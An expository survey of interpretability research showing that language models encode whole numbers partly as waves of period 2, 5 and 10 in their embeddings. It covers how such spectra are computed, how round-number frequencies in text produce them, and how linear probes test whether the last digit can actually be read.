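# Fourier Features in Language Models' Number Embeddings and Arithmetic

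## Numbers inside a language model, and how waves can encode them

Language models, the programs that predict how a text continues, store whole numbers partly as repeating waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the vectors that stand for numbers at the input of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2-XL. They found unusually strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers separates even from odd, and one that repeats every 10 follows the last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods in models of several other designs, but they warn that a strong wave does not guarantee that a simple classifier can read the last digit from the vector.

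### From a prompt to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues use the prompt "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" as their running example. The correct continuation is 108. GPT-2-XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Many words are a single token, and so is each whole number from 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives ranges of 0 to 361 for GPT-J, 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 0 to 999 for Llama 3.1. The token for 108 is an entry in a list, and nothing in the entry relates it to 107 or to the digit 8. The model had to learn anything it represents about the size or last digit of 108 in training.

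Each token then gets a vector from a table, its embedding. The model adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text, and the sum is the starting value, h(0), of the residual stream at that position. Every layer l adds two more vectors to the stream:

h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

The attention layer computes its output, Attn(l), from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, so it can move information from one token to another. The MLP layer transforms the vector at a single position.

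The model makes its prediction at the last token, the colon. The vector there starts with no information about 15 or 93, and only attention can bring that information in. After layer 48, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, W, to get one logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues keep only the 521 logits for the numbers from 0 to 520, and the answer is right if 108 has the highest one.

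Each attention and MLP layer only adds its output to the residual stream, and multiplication by W distributes over a sum, so the final logits are the sum of a starting term and 96 contributions, W·Attn(l) and W·MLP(l) for each of the 48 layers. A researcher can therefore examine a single attention or MLP layer to see which numbers' logits it raises.

A single coordinate of the embedding has a value for each number token n, and the logits have a value for each candidate answer n. Both are lists indexed by whole numbers, so the same mathematics applies to them.

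### Waves over the whole numbers

A wave over the whole numbers has the form

x(n) = A cos(2πn/T − φ)

where T is the period, the number of steps after which the wave repeats, and 1/T is its frequency. The amplitude A gives the height. The phase φ fixes where the peaks fall: with T = 10 and φ = 288° they fall on 8, 18, 28 and so on, 108 among them. The same wave equals a·cos(2πn/T) + b·sin(2πn/T), with a = A cos φ and b = A sin φ. A model that can weight a cosine and a sine separately can thus put the peaks anywhere.

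The discrete Fourier transform takes any list of N values and splits it into a constant and waves of period N, N/2, N/3 and so on. For the embedding e(n), Fu and colleagues write the component with frequency k/N as

F(k/N) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πi·kn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N−1

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine into one complex number. In each coordinate of the result, the magnitude is the strength of the wave with period N/k, and the angle is its phase. Summing the squared magnitudes over all coordinates gives the power at that period, a single number for the whole vector. A spike is a period with much more power than neighbouring periods.

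Adding all the waves back together restores the original list exactly. This works for any list, even random numbers, so any model's embeddings have a Fourier decomposition. The discovery is that a few periods hold far more than an even share of the power.

The choice of N determines which periods are available. Zhou and colleagues use N = 520, so component 52 has period 10, component 104 has period 5 and component 260 has period 2. They call components 50 and above "high-frequency", which means periods of about 10 or less. If N is not divisible by 10, no component has a period of exactly 10, and a wave with that period is spread over several neighbouring components. Kantamneni and Tegmark left out 361, the largest number GPT-J represents as a single token, because 360 has more divisors.

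No component has a period shorter than 2, because at whole numbers any faster wave matches a slower one, apart from the sign of its sine. For example, a wave with period 10/9 makes nine turns in ten steps. At whole numbers, its cosine is cos(2π·9n/10) = cos(2πn − 2πn/10) = cos(2πn/10), the same as for a wave of period 10, and its sine is the negative of the slower wave's. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) plotted only the first 56 frequencies for this reason in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, their study of a small network with 113 number tokens. At period 2, the cosine alternates between +1 and −1, and the sine is zero at every whole number.

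### Where 108 sits

A cosine and a sine of the same period T place each number n on a circle, at the point (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)). Each step from n to n + 1 moves the point by 1/T of a turn. With a period of 10, counting from 0 to 108 moves the point around the circle ten times and then another eight-tenths of a turn. Full turns bring the point back to where it started, so 108 lands at 288°, the point (0.31, −0.95), along with all other whole numbers that end in 8. Numbers that have the same remainder when divided by T form a residue class.

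Kantamneni and Tegmark describe numbers with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On those circles, 108 and some of its neighbours have these angles:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 352.8° |
| 107 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 25.2° |
| 108 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 28.8° |
| 118 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 64.8° |

An angle of 216° on the period-5 circle means the number has a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so its last digit is 3 or 8. An angle of 0° on the period-2 circle means the number is even, so the last digit is 8. By the Chinese remainder theorem, this works for all ten digits because 2 and 5 have no common factor, so each last digit gives a different pair of remainders.

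Period 10 alone also determines the last digit, so a code with periods 2, 5 and 10 is redundant. The redundancy may still be useful. On circles of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.62 apart at period 10, 1.18 apart at period 5 and 2 apart at period 2. A disturbance large enough to turn an 8 into a 7 on the period-10 circle could therefore be too small to change the parity on the period-2 circle.

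The first three columns are identical for 98, 108 and 118, so waves of period 2, 5 or 10 cannot distinguish these numbers. The circle of period 100 can, but it puts 108 and 208 at the same point. Separating 108 from 208 requires a wave with a period longer than 100, or a linear component that grows with n.

Slow waves have the opposite weakness, because they barely separate neighbouring numbers. On the circle of period 100, 107 and 108 are only 3.6° apart, and with period 520 the gap shrinks to 0.7°. If a layer adds a wave of period 520 to the logits and the wave peaks at 108, then 107 scores lower than 108 by less than 0.01% of the wave's amplitude. A wave of period 2 that peaks at 108 gives 107 the lowest possible score. Zhou and colleagues explain the two kinds of component along these lines. In their account, a slow wave raises the scores of all the numbers around 108, even if its peak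 is slightly off, and the fast waves determine which of those numbers scores highest.

Circles also suit addition, because adding two numbers adds their angles. With a period of 10, 15 sits at 180° and 93 at 108°. Those angles add up to 288°, which is the angle for 15 + 93 = 108.

### Periods of 2.5 and 3.3

Zhou and colleagues report a strong component of period 2.5 in the embeddings of GPT-2-XL as well, and one of about 3.3 in the logits of a copy they trained on multiplication. These are harmonics of waves with periods 5 and 10, since the first makes two full turns in 5 steps and the second makes three in 10.

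The jth harmonic of period T makes j turns in T steps, so the angle of n is 2πjn/T. If n is written as mT + r, where r is the remainder, the angle becomes 2πjm + 2πjr/T. The first term is a whole number of turns, so only r affects the position on the circle. Fu and colleagues use this step in their proof that the harmonics of T contain all the differences between the average embeddings of the residue classes. At period 2.5, 108 lies at 72° together with 98 and 103, which also share its angle at period 5. At period 10/3, it lies at 144° with all other numbers that end in 8. The ten final digits still have separate positions at this period, but their order round the circle is 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3.

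So a harmonic adds no new fact about the number. It can make an old one easier to use. A single wave of period 10 with its peak at 8 still gives numbers that end in 7 or 9 about 81% of the peak value, which is a poor way to pick out one digit. Now add the harmonics. With m = n − 8, the sum

1 + 2cos(2πm/10) + 2cos(4πm/10) + 2cos(6πm/10) + 2cos(8πm/10) + cos(πm)

equals 10 if n ends in 8 and 0 if it ends in anything else. Its waves have the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. Any quantity that depends on the last digit alone is some mixture of these five waves and a constant, so spikes at 2.5 and 3.3 fit a last-digit code whose shape is not a plain sine wave.

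### A size code and a periodic code

A model could encode a number by its size, along one direction of the vector space, with 108 a little further out than 107. Researchers who looked for such a direction found one. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the residual stream. The predicted and true values correlated strongly at every layer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reported probes for log-magnitude in Mistral-7B that explain over 99.8% of the variance on a dataset mixing decimals with scientific notation.

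A probe can reach figures like that without recovering anything about the last digit. If a probe for the numbers from 0 to 999, on the plain scale, gets the hundreds and tens right but puts 4.5 in place of every last digit, it still explains 99.99% of the variance. Zhu and colleagues saw this imprecision in their own results, where fewer than half of the probe's predictions on every layer came within 1% of the true number. For 5,000, an error of 1% is already 50. A search for size would not find the periodic part by accident either. Over the numbers from 0 to 999, the wave of period 2 has a correlation of about −0.002 with n.

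Models' arithmetic mistakes hinted that they encode numbers by something other than size. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers each and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model encoded numbers by size, noise in that encoding should mostly produce near misses.

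Levy and Geva propose instead that the model keeps a separate circle for each decimal digit t, with t at (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)). The last digit's circle is the circle of period 10. The tens digit's circle differs from a wave of period 100, because the tens digit stays the same from 100 to 109 and changes at 110, whereas the wave moves by 3.6° each time the number increases by 1. They also suggest why a model might learn to store digits rather than size. If the model stores size, an error of 1% turns 120 into 121, but an error of 1% in each digit is too small to change any of them. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, and they say other codes may exist in the same vectors.

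A vector with thousands of coordinates has room for both codes. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number's representation as one linear component plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The number 108 therefore has nine values: 108 itself, then the cosine and sine pairs (1, 0), (−0.81, −0.59), (0.31, −0.95) and (0.88, 0.48). A line combined with a single circle traces a helix, and they also call the four-circle version a helix.

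Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, learn circular codes for numbers. When Liu and colleagues trained their toy networks on ordinary addition, the embeddings formed a straight line. Ordinary sums do not wrap round, and neither do most of the numbers in a language model's training text, so it was reasonable to expect a line in language models too.

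## The frequency spectrum of number embeddings

Zhou and colleagues tested that expectation on GPT-2-XL by computing the frequency spectrum of its embedding table. The calculation needs only the table, so it can be done without running the model on prompts or addition problems.

### Computing the spectrum

An embedding in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 coordinates, so the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520, stacked in order, make a table of 521 rows and 1,600 columns. Zhou and colleagues apply the Fourier transform to each column separately, which gives each wave 1,600 strengths, one per column. The sum of the squares of these strengths is the wave's power, and the square root of the power is its height in the spectrum.

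Combining the columns is necessary because a model need not represent parity or the last digit in a single coordinate. It can spread a wave over hundreds of columns, none of which looks periodic by itself. Summing the columns' power also reduces random variation. In a single column of random numbers, the power at one frequency is often several times the power at the next. Over 1,600 independent random columns, the total power typically varies by only 2 or 3% from one frequency to another.

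Real embeddings would not have such a flat spectrum even if they contained no periodic code. Suppose one coordinate grows in proportion to n. Building a straight line takes waves of every available period, so the transform of this coordinate has some strength at every period. Over 520 numbers, the component of period 520 is about 165 times as strong as the component of period 2, with a smooth slope in between. A code for size therefore raises the long-period end of the spectrum without creating a spike at period 10, which is why a spike is defined by comparing a period with its neighbours.

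Other groups vary the last steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark centre the data before the transform and average the magnitudes over the coordinates. Fu and colleagues divide the spectrum by its median, which lets them plot models with very different vector lengths on one scale. The spikes stay at the same periods under all three methods, but comparisons of their heights across studies mean little.

### GPT-2-XL and GPT-J

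The published spectrum of GPT-2-XL, with its spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, comes from a copy of the model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on addition questions. We can't tell from that spectrum alone whether ordinary text or the extra training produced the waves. Zhou and colleagues also found similar patterns in the embeddings of 0 to 520 in other pretrained models, which suggests that ordinary text produced them.

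They also mapped GPT-2's number embeddings using t-SNE, which lays out high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, and k-means, which sorts points into a preset number of groups, here ten. The groups followed the size of the numbers and whether they were multiples of 10. The map is weak evidence, since k-means returns ten groups from any data and t-SNE distorts the larger distances. Still, apart from size, the visible division is between multiples of 10 and other numbers, which hints that the embeddings distinguish a last digit of 0 more strongly than other last digits.

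Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the numbers 0 to 360 and took the residual stream after layer 0, the first attention and MLP layer. They chose layer 0 because earlier work had found that it matters for numerical tasks. The frequency spectrum of these activations reflects the embedding plus whatever the first layer adds, and it has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

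The spectrum of GPT-J also has strong components at long periods, but Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of interpreting these as waves. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, position along this direction is almost linear in n. For 0 to 360, it jumps sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to place three-digit numbers in a somewhat different region of its vector space. Such a jump adds power at all frequencies, mostly at long periods, so not every component it produces should be treated as a separate feature of the model.

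Pairwise comparisons of the numbers from 0 to 99 also show a clear period of 10, both in the distance between two vectors and in the angle between them. These comparisons do not use a Fourier transform, so they support the period-10 spike independently. The distances also contain a trace of the size code. Starting from a single-digit number, the distance grows in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and over the whole range to 99 it keeps growing, though more slowly.

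### How the range of numbers changes the result

Kantamneni and Tegmark computed GPT-J's spectrum from 360 numbers rather than 361. They show in an appendix that the spike at period 2 is prominent with 360 numbers but missing with 361.

Adding one number to the range changes the spectrum but cannot remove parity from the model. The change comes from spectral leakage, the spreading of a wave across nearby frequencies when its period does not fit evenly into the range. A wave of period T completes N/T cycles over N numbers. If N/T is not a whole number, the nearest frequency component has only a fraction of the wave's true amplitude, approximately sin(πx)/(πx), where x is the distance from N/T to the nearest whole number.

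| Period | Turns in 360 numbers | Turns in 361 numbers | Height left with 361 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 36.1 | 98% |
| 5 | 72 | 72.2 | 94% |
| 2 | 180 | 180.5 | 64% |

Period 2 loses the most strength because 180.5 falls exactly halfway between two components. The lost strength also raises the neighbouring components, against which a reader judges the spike. Together these could well hide a modest spike, while the spikes at periods 5 and 10 hardly change.

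Kantamneni and Tegmark call this sensitivity a limitation and describe their Fourier analysis as preliminary. They keep period 2 in their account of GPT-J because of later experiments in which they intervened on the running model and examined single neurons. A missing spike in the spectrum is weak evidence that a period is absent unless the length of the range is a multiple of that period. Zhou and colleagues have 521 numbers but avoid the problem by using waves that fit exactly into 520 steps, with the minor drawback that 0 and 520 sit at the same point of every wave. Llama 3's range of 0 to 999 has a length of 1,000, which is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10.

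### The same spikes across many designs

The models in these two studies are all transformers. Fu and colleagues extended the survey to a more varied set of models, all trained on human text. Their transformers include GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. They also examined Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear, which they class as non-transformers. These rely wholly or largely on a running memory that they update with each token, whereas a transformer uses attention to access all earlier tokens. All of these models have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

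GloVe and FastText embeddings also have these spikes. Both methods date from the 2010s and give each word a vector according to the words it tends to appear near. Neither has layers that could carry out an addition. FastText's spikes could come partly from spelling, because in its standard form it builds a word's vector partly from pieces of the word's spelling, and numbers with the same final digits share some of those pieces. GloVe ignores spelling and treats 108 and 118 as unrelated words, so its spikes must come from the way people use numbers in text.

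At least one model, OLMo 2 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, is a partial exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined the embeddings of 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Most had sparse Fourier transforms, with power concentrated at a few frequencies, but OLMo 2 32B showed little of this pattern. This judgement is based on inspecting plots and is supported by a wave-based probe's poor results on the same model. Smaller OLMo 2 models do show the pattern, so the family's general design is unlikely to explain its absence. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) makes the stronger claim, based on probes in six models, that number representations are "always sinusoidal", though "nearly always" would fit the published results better.

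Fu and colleagues call the agreement convergent evolution, after the biological term for unrelated species developing the same trait under the same pressures. The number of systems in the survey can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of them learned from human writing. A regularity in that writing could affect every system, and the survey would then be measuring the same fact many times.

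### Spikes in a plain count of numbers

To see how much of the pattern is already in the text, Fu and colleagues counted how often each number token from 0 to 999 occurs in 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The spectrum of these counts, computed without any model, has the same spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. They found that small numbers occur more often than large ones, and round numbers more often than unround numbers of similar size. They review several reasons for the preference for round numbers. A speaker may round an audience of 99 up to 100, or say "a thousand people" because nobody counted. Customs such as selling things in packs of ten and celebrating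 25th and 50th anniversaries add to the effect. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found that size and roundness also affect how often numbers appear in Dutch, German and French texts.

To see how this preference turns into spikes, suppose that writers use every number once, except that they use numbers ending in 0 three times and numbers ending in 5 twice. The extra occurrences form two evenly spaced series, with two at each multiple of 10 and one at each of 5, 15, 25 and so on. Every wave whose period fits into 10 a whole number of times peaks at the multiples of 10, so the first series contributes equally to them all. Numbers ending in 5 fall on peaks of some of these waves and troughs of the others.

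| Period | From numbers ending in 0 | From numbers ending in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3.3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Because this list depends only on the last digit, its spectrum contains only these five periods and a constant. The five include all four periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. The spike at 2 appears because the most popular numbers, those ending in 0, are even, and it does not require a separate preference for even numbers.

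The proof by Fu and colleagues about harmonics and residue classes holds for any list. It also shows that if N is a multiple of T, the total power at T and its harmonics equals N times the variance of the residue classes' averages. In the example, the ten averages are one 3, one 2 and eight 1s. Their variance is 0.41, so over 1,000 numbers the total power at the five periods is 410.

Real counts fall as numbers get larger, which adds a slope at the long-period end of the spectrum. Numbers that name recent years are more common than their roundness would suggest. The token for 500 also occurs in longer numbers such as 1,500, so counting tokens is not quite the same as counting numbers. Jansen and Pollmann found that "10-ness", "5-ness", "2-ness" and "2½-ness", which are linguists' terms for degrees of roundness, predict how common a number is. These labels contain the same figures as the four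 periods in GPT-2-XL but mean something different. A number has 2-ness if it equals 2, 20, 200 or another power of ten doubled, multiplied by a whole number from 1 to 9. So 40 has 2-ness and 22 does not, whereas a wave of period 2 has the same value at every even number.

### What follows from a spike

A spike at period 10 shows that the embeddings vary with the last digit, on average over the whole range, but not that all ten digits differ. In the example above, all numbers ending in 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 or 9 have the same count, so the count can't distinguish odd from even numbers within that group, even though the spectrum has a spike at period 2.

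Embeddings have many more coordinates than a count and may contain much more about each digit, but the spectrum cannot show whether they do. Summing over coordinates discards each wave's direction and any information about whether other differences between the numbers obscure the wave. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10, but a linear classifier could read the last digit only from the transformer's embeddings. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the plain counts, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its embeddings recorded little about a number beyond how common it is.

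The spectrum of the embeddings also cannot show whether later layers use the waves to add. The waves could influence every sum or none, and the spectrum would be the same, because it describes only the embedding table. Strong waves in the table are also not necessary for accurate addition. OLMo 2 32B lacks them, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong when Kadlčík and colleagues tested it on pairs of numbers below 500, though it may build periodic features in a later layer.

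## Whether the last digit can be read from an embedding

Researchers can test directly whether a vector contains a number's last digit by training a probe, a small model that predicts the digit from the vector. They fit the probe on some numbers and test it on others, leaving the language model unchanged. The probe is usually linear, so it can only compute weighted sums of the vector's coordinates. If such a simple probe succeeds, the vector must already hold the digit in an accessible form.

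The test on unseen numbers is essential because, with 1,000 numbers and 1,024 coordinates, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, even random ones. A perfect score on the training numbers therefore doesn't show that the embeddings encode the last digit.

### Probes for size

To train their size probes, Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits, and fitted a separate probe to each layer's residual stream, h:

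log₂(x) ≈ w·h + b

They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. To test whether the predictions were imprecise because the probe was linear, they also trained a small neural network probe with 256 hidden units. It did no better, so they concluded that the models encode numbers linearly or nearly linearly.

However, both probes predicted log₂(x), which changes by only 0.0003 from 5,000 to 5,001, so even a flexible probe gains almost nothing from the last digit. The comparison supports a roughly linear code for size but doesn't show whether the same vectors also encode digits.

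### Probes for digits

Levy and Geva kept the probe linear and changed the target. Their probe tries to map the vector to digit t's point on its circle, with any base b in place of 10:

P·h ≈ (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

Multiplying the angle of the predicted point by b/2π gives the digit. They entered the numbers up to 2,000 into Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, fitted one probe per digit on 1,800 of them, and tested on the other 200. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. In base 10, accuracy from layer 3 onwards averaged 91% for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, accuracy was 100%.

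Accuracy was 20% or less in most other bases, although base 5 did better. When Levy and Geva treated the whole number as one digit in base 2,000, accuracy fell below 1%. This is unsurprising, because neighbouring numbers on the base-2,000 circle are only 0.18° apart, compared with 36° for decimal digits. But wide spacing alone can't explain the success of base 10, because base 9 digits are 40° apart and numbers up to 2,000 need four digits in either base.

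The decimal code does not depend on one way of splitting numbers, since Llama 3 has single tokens for the numbers up to 999 and Mistral's tokenizer splits every number into digits. The Llama probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words, which they had not been trained on. For "zero" to "fifty", they got 68.6% right at the best layer.

Zhu and colleagues found their size code in Mistral 7B too, so one model can have both codes, and which one a researcher finds depends on what the probe is trained to predict. Another of Levy and Geva's tests suggests that Llama 3 8B does not rely on size alone even when comparing numbers. They asked it which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. With a pure size code, 121 and 122 should be much harder to compare than 121 and 821, but the model was right for 94% of the pairs that differed in the units, 97% for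 the tens and 92% for the hundreds.

### Reading the whole number at once

Kadlčík and colleagues tried to recover the exact number from its input embedding, before any layer has processed it. An ordinary classifier doesn't work for this because it learns separate weights for each answer, and each number has only one embedding. If the embedding of 108 is left out of training, the classifier can't learn the weights for the answer "108".

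Their solution was to describe each candidate answer n by a list of sines and cosines, s(n). The probe compresses the embedding e to 100 values and gives every candidate from 0 to 999 a score:

score(n) = (W_out·s(n)) · (W_in·e)

The probe learns only the two matrices W_in and W_out. Because s(n) follows a formula, the probe can give a sensible score to a number missing from its training data. Kadlčík and colleagues compared this sinusoidal probe with a linear one, a logarithmic one like Zhu's, and one that describes each candidate by its binary digits.

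The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate in almost every case, and it was nearly perfect for most models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. On Llama 3 1B it got four numbers out of 1,000 wrong (0, 4, 977 and 999). Its accuracy dropped to zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order, so its accuracy on the real embeddings does not come from the probe alone. The probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, but those embeddings could still contain the exact number in a form other than waves.

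*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extends the method to later layers and to ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Its probe also learns the frequency, phase and amplitude of each wave. Across six models, accuracy exceeded 90% in most tests and was lowest mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary sentences. Findings from the many probing studies that use only bare sums may therefore not apply to ordinary text.

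### Why power at period 10 is not enough

These probes succeed on models that have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but Fu and colleagues proved that the spikes do not guarantee this success.

Their Theorem 1 compares two kinds of spread among the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to N − 1, grouped into residue classes modulo T. The between-class scatter is the spread of the class averages, μ_r, around the average of all the embeddings, μ. The within-class scatter is the spread of individual embeddings around their own class's average. For T = 10, the between-class scatter depends on, for example, how far the average embedding of numbers ending in 8 is from that of numbers ending in 7, and the within-class scatter depends on how much the embeddings of numbers such as 8, 108 and 998 differ from one another.

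If T divides N, the identity used earlier for the counts of numbers links this between-class scatter to Φ_T, the total power at period T and its harmonics:

Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖², summed over r = 0, …, T−1

To prove this, Fu and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the T class averages. Its coefficients equal those of the full embedding table at the harmonics of T, up to a constant factor. The transform preserves sums of squares, so the two sides are equal. The power at all other frequencies, again divided by N, equals the total within-class scatter.

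If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide. Logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues use, then cannot beat chance, because its best fit gives every class the same probability when the classes are equally large. The theorem states that no linear probe can beat chance, which is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have the embedding 0. Both averages are 0, yet a cut at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

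The second half of the theorem is that a large Φ_T does not guarantee success. Fu and colleagues prove it with an embedding that has a single coordinate:

e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋

Here n mod T is the remainder and ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of complete blocks of T below n. For T = 10 these are the last digit and everything before it, so 108 has the value 8A + 10B. One of their illustrations uses the numbers from 0 to 999 with A = 5 and compares a small B with a large one:

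| | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Value for 107 | 35.3 | 345 |
| Value for 108 | 40.3 | 350 |
| Value for 112 | 10.33 | 351 |
| Value for 118 | 40.33 | 381 |
| Between-class scatter | 206 | 206 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.75 | about 800,000 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | about 11% |

With the small B, all the numbers ending in 8 have values between 40 and 43, and no other numbers do. With the large B, they range from 40 to 3,109, with numbers of every other ending among them. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, and each long interval contains all ten last digits in nearly equal shares. The power at period 10 is the same for both values of B, and when B is 31 it still forms a visible spike, with about 2.6 times the power of the neighbouring frequencies.

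The term with B is in effect a size code, since the embedding equals 5n when B is 50. This size code and the last-digit code can interfere only if they share a direction. Suppose an embedding instead has two coordinates, with 5 times the last digit in the first and 31 times the block number in the second. Its power spectrum and both totals of scatter are exactly the same as for the single coordinate with B = 31, but a linear probe can now give the second coordinate zero weight and read the last digit of every number correctly.

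Whether the last digit can be read depends on how large the between-class scatter is relative to the within-class scatter along the best available direction. Fu and colleagues measure this ratio with Fisher's discriminant. They show that a given Φ_T determines the ratio only to within a factor of T − 1 times the condition number, which is the within-class scatter in its widest direction divided by the within-class scatter in its narrowest. A high condition number means that the within-class scatter is concentrated in certain directions. If the periodic signal lies in those directions too, the classes overlap.

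### Three networks trained on the same text

In their comparison of a transformer with an LSTM, Fu and colleagues also included a Gated DeltaNet, a modern network with a running memory, and trained all three on the same 10 billion tokens. They measured probe accuracy by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification, whatever the number of classes. For parity, kappa was 96% with the transformer's embeddings and 95% with the Gated DeltaNet's. For the last digit, it was 85% with the transformer's and 78% with the Gated DeltaNet's. A kappa of 85% corresponds to classifying about 87% of last digits correctly.

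The LSTM stayed at chance for every modulus, despite its greater Fourier power at period 10. Its Fisher discriminant was about a hundred times smaller. Its condition number was 8,569, so the upper and lower bounds that the theorem places on the discriminant, given the power, differ by a factor of about 77,000.

Outside its embedding table, the LSTM had 101 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 189 million, and Fu and colleagues trained it with a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Neither difference seems to explain the result. A transformer trained with the LSTM's optimizer still reached 72% for the last digit, and reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 changed nothing. Giving the LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer's residual stream, did help. The condition number fell to 1,048, and kappa rose to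 85% for parity and 39% for the last digit.

The transformer's kappa for the remainder modulo 5 was oddly low, at 63.5%. The last digit determines that remainder, so the last-digit probe could have predicted it with a kappa of at least 83%. The direct probe has a harder task because it must put 3 and 8 in the same class even though they are at opposite points of the period-10 circle. To group them linearly, it needs a clear wave of period 5 or 2.5. Here too, the low score is partly due to how the task was framed.

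### Pretrained models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Fu and colleagues then applied the same linear probe to the embeddings of eight pretrained models, using the numbers below 1,000 that each tokenizer keeps whole. These are the kappa values, in percent:

| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 5 | Mod 10 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 | Mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
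| GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

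The probe easily reads the last digit from the embeddings of GPT-2-XL, the model in which Zhou and colleagues first reported the spikes. Fu and colleagues cite that study as an example of an unreliable inference from spectra, and their theorem shows that the spectrum alone could not establish that the last digit is readable. For GPT-2-XL, though, the probe confirms the study's conclusion.

The remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 depend on all the digits of a number, not just the last one. For 3 and 9, a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. A linear probe can add up separate contributions from the hundreds, tens and units, but it cannot reduce the total modulo 3 or 9. If an embedding encoded each of the three digits separately and nothing else, the class averages for these moduli would be almost the same and the probe would fail. The scores near 99% for modulus 3 in Mamba 2.8B,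 Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 therefore suggest that these embeddings encode more than the separate digits. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek-V3 also has high scores for 7 and 9. It is by far the largest, but it differs from the others in too many other ways for this comparison to show that size is the cause.

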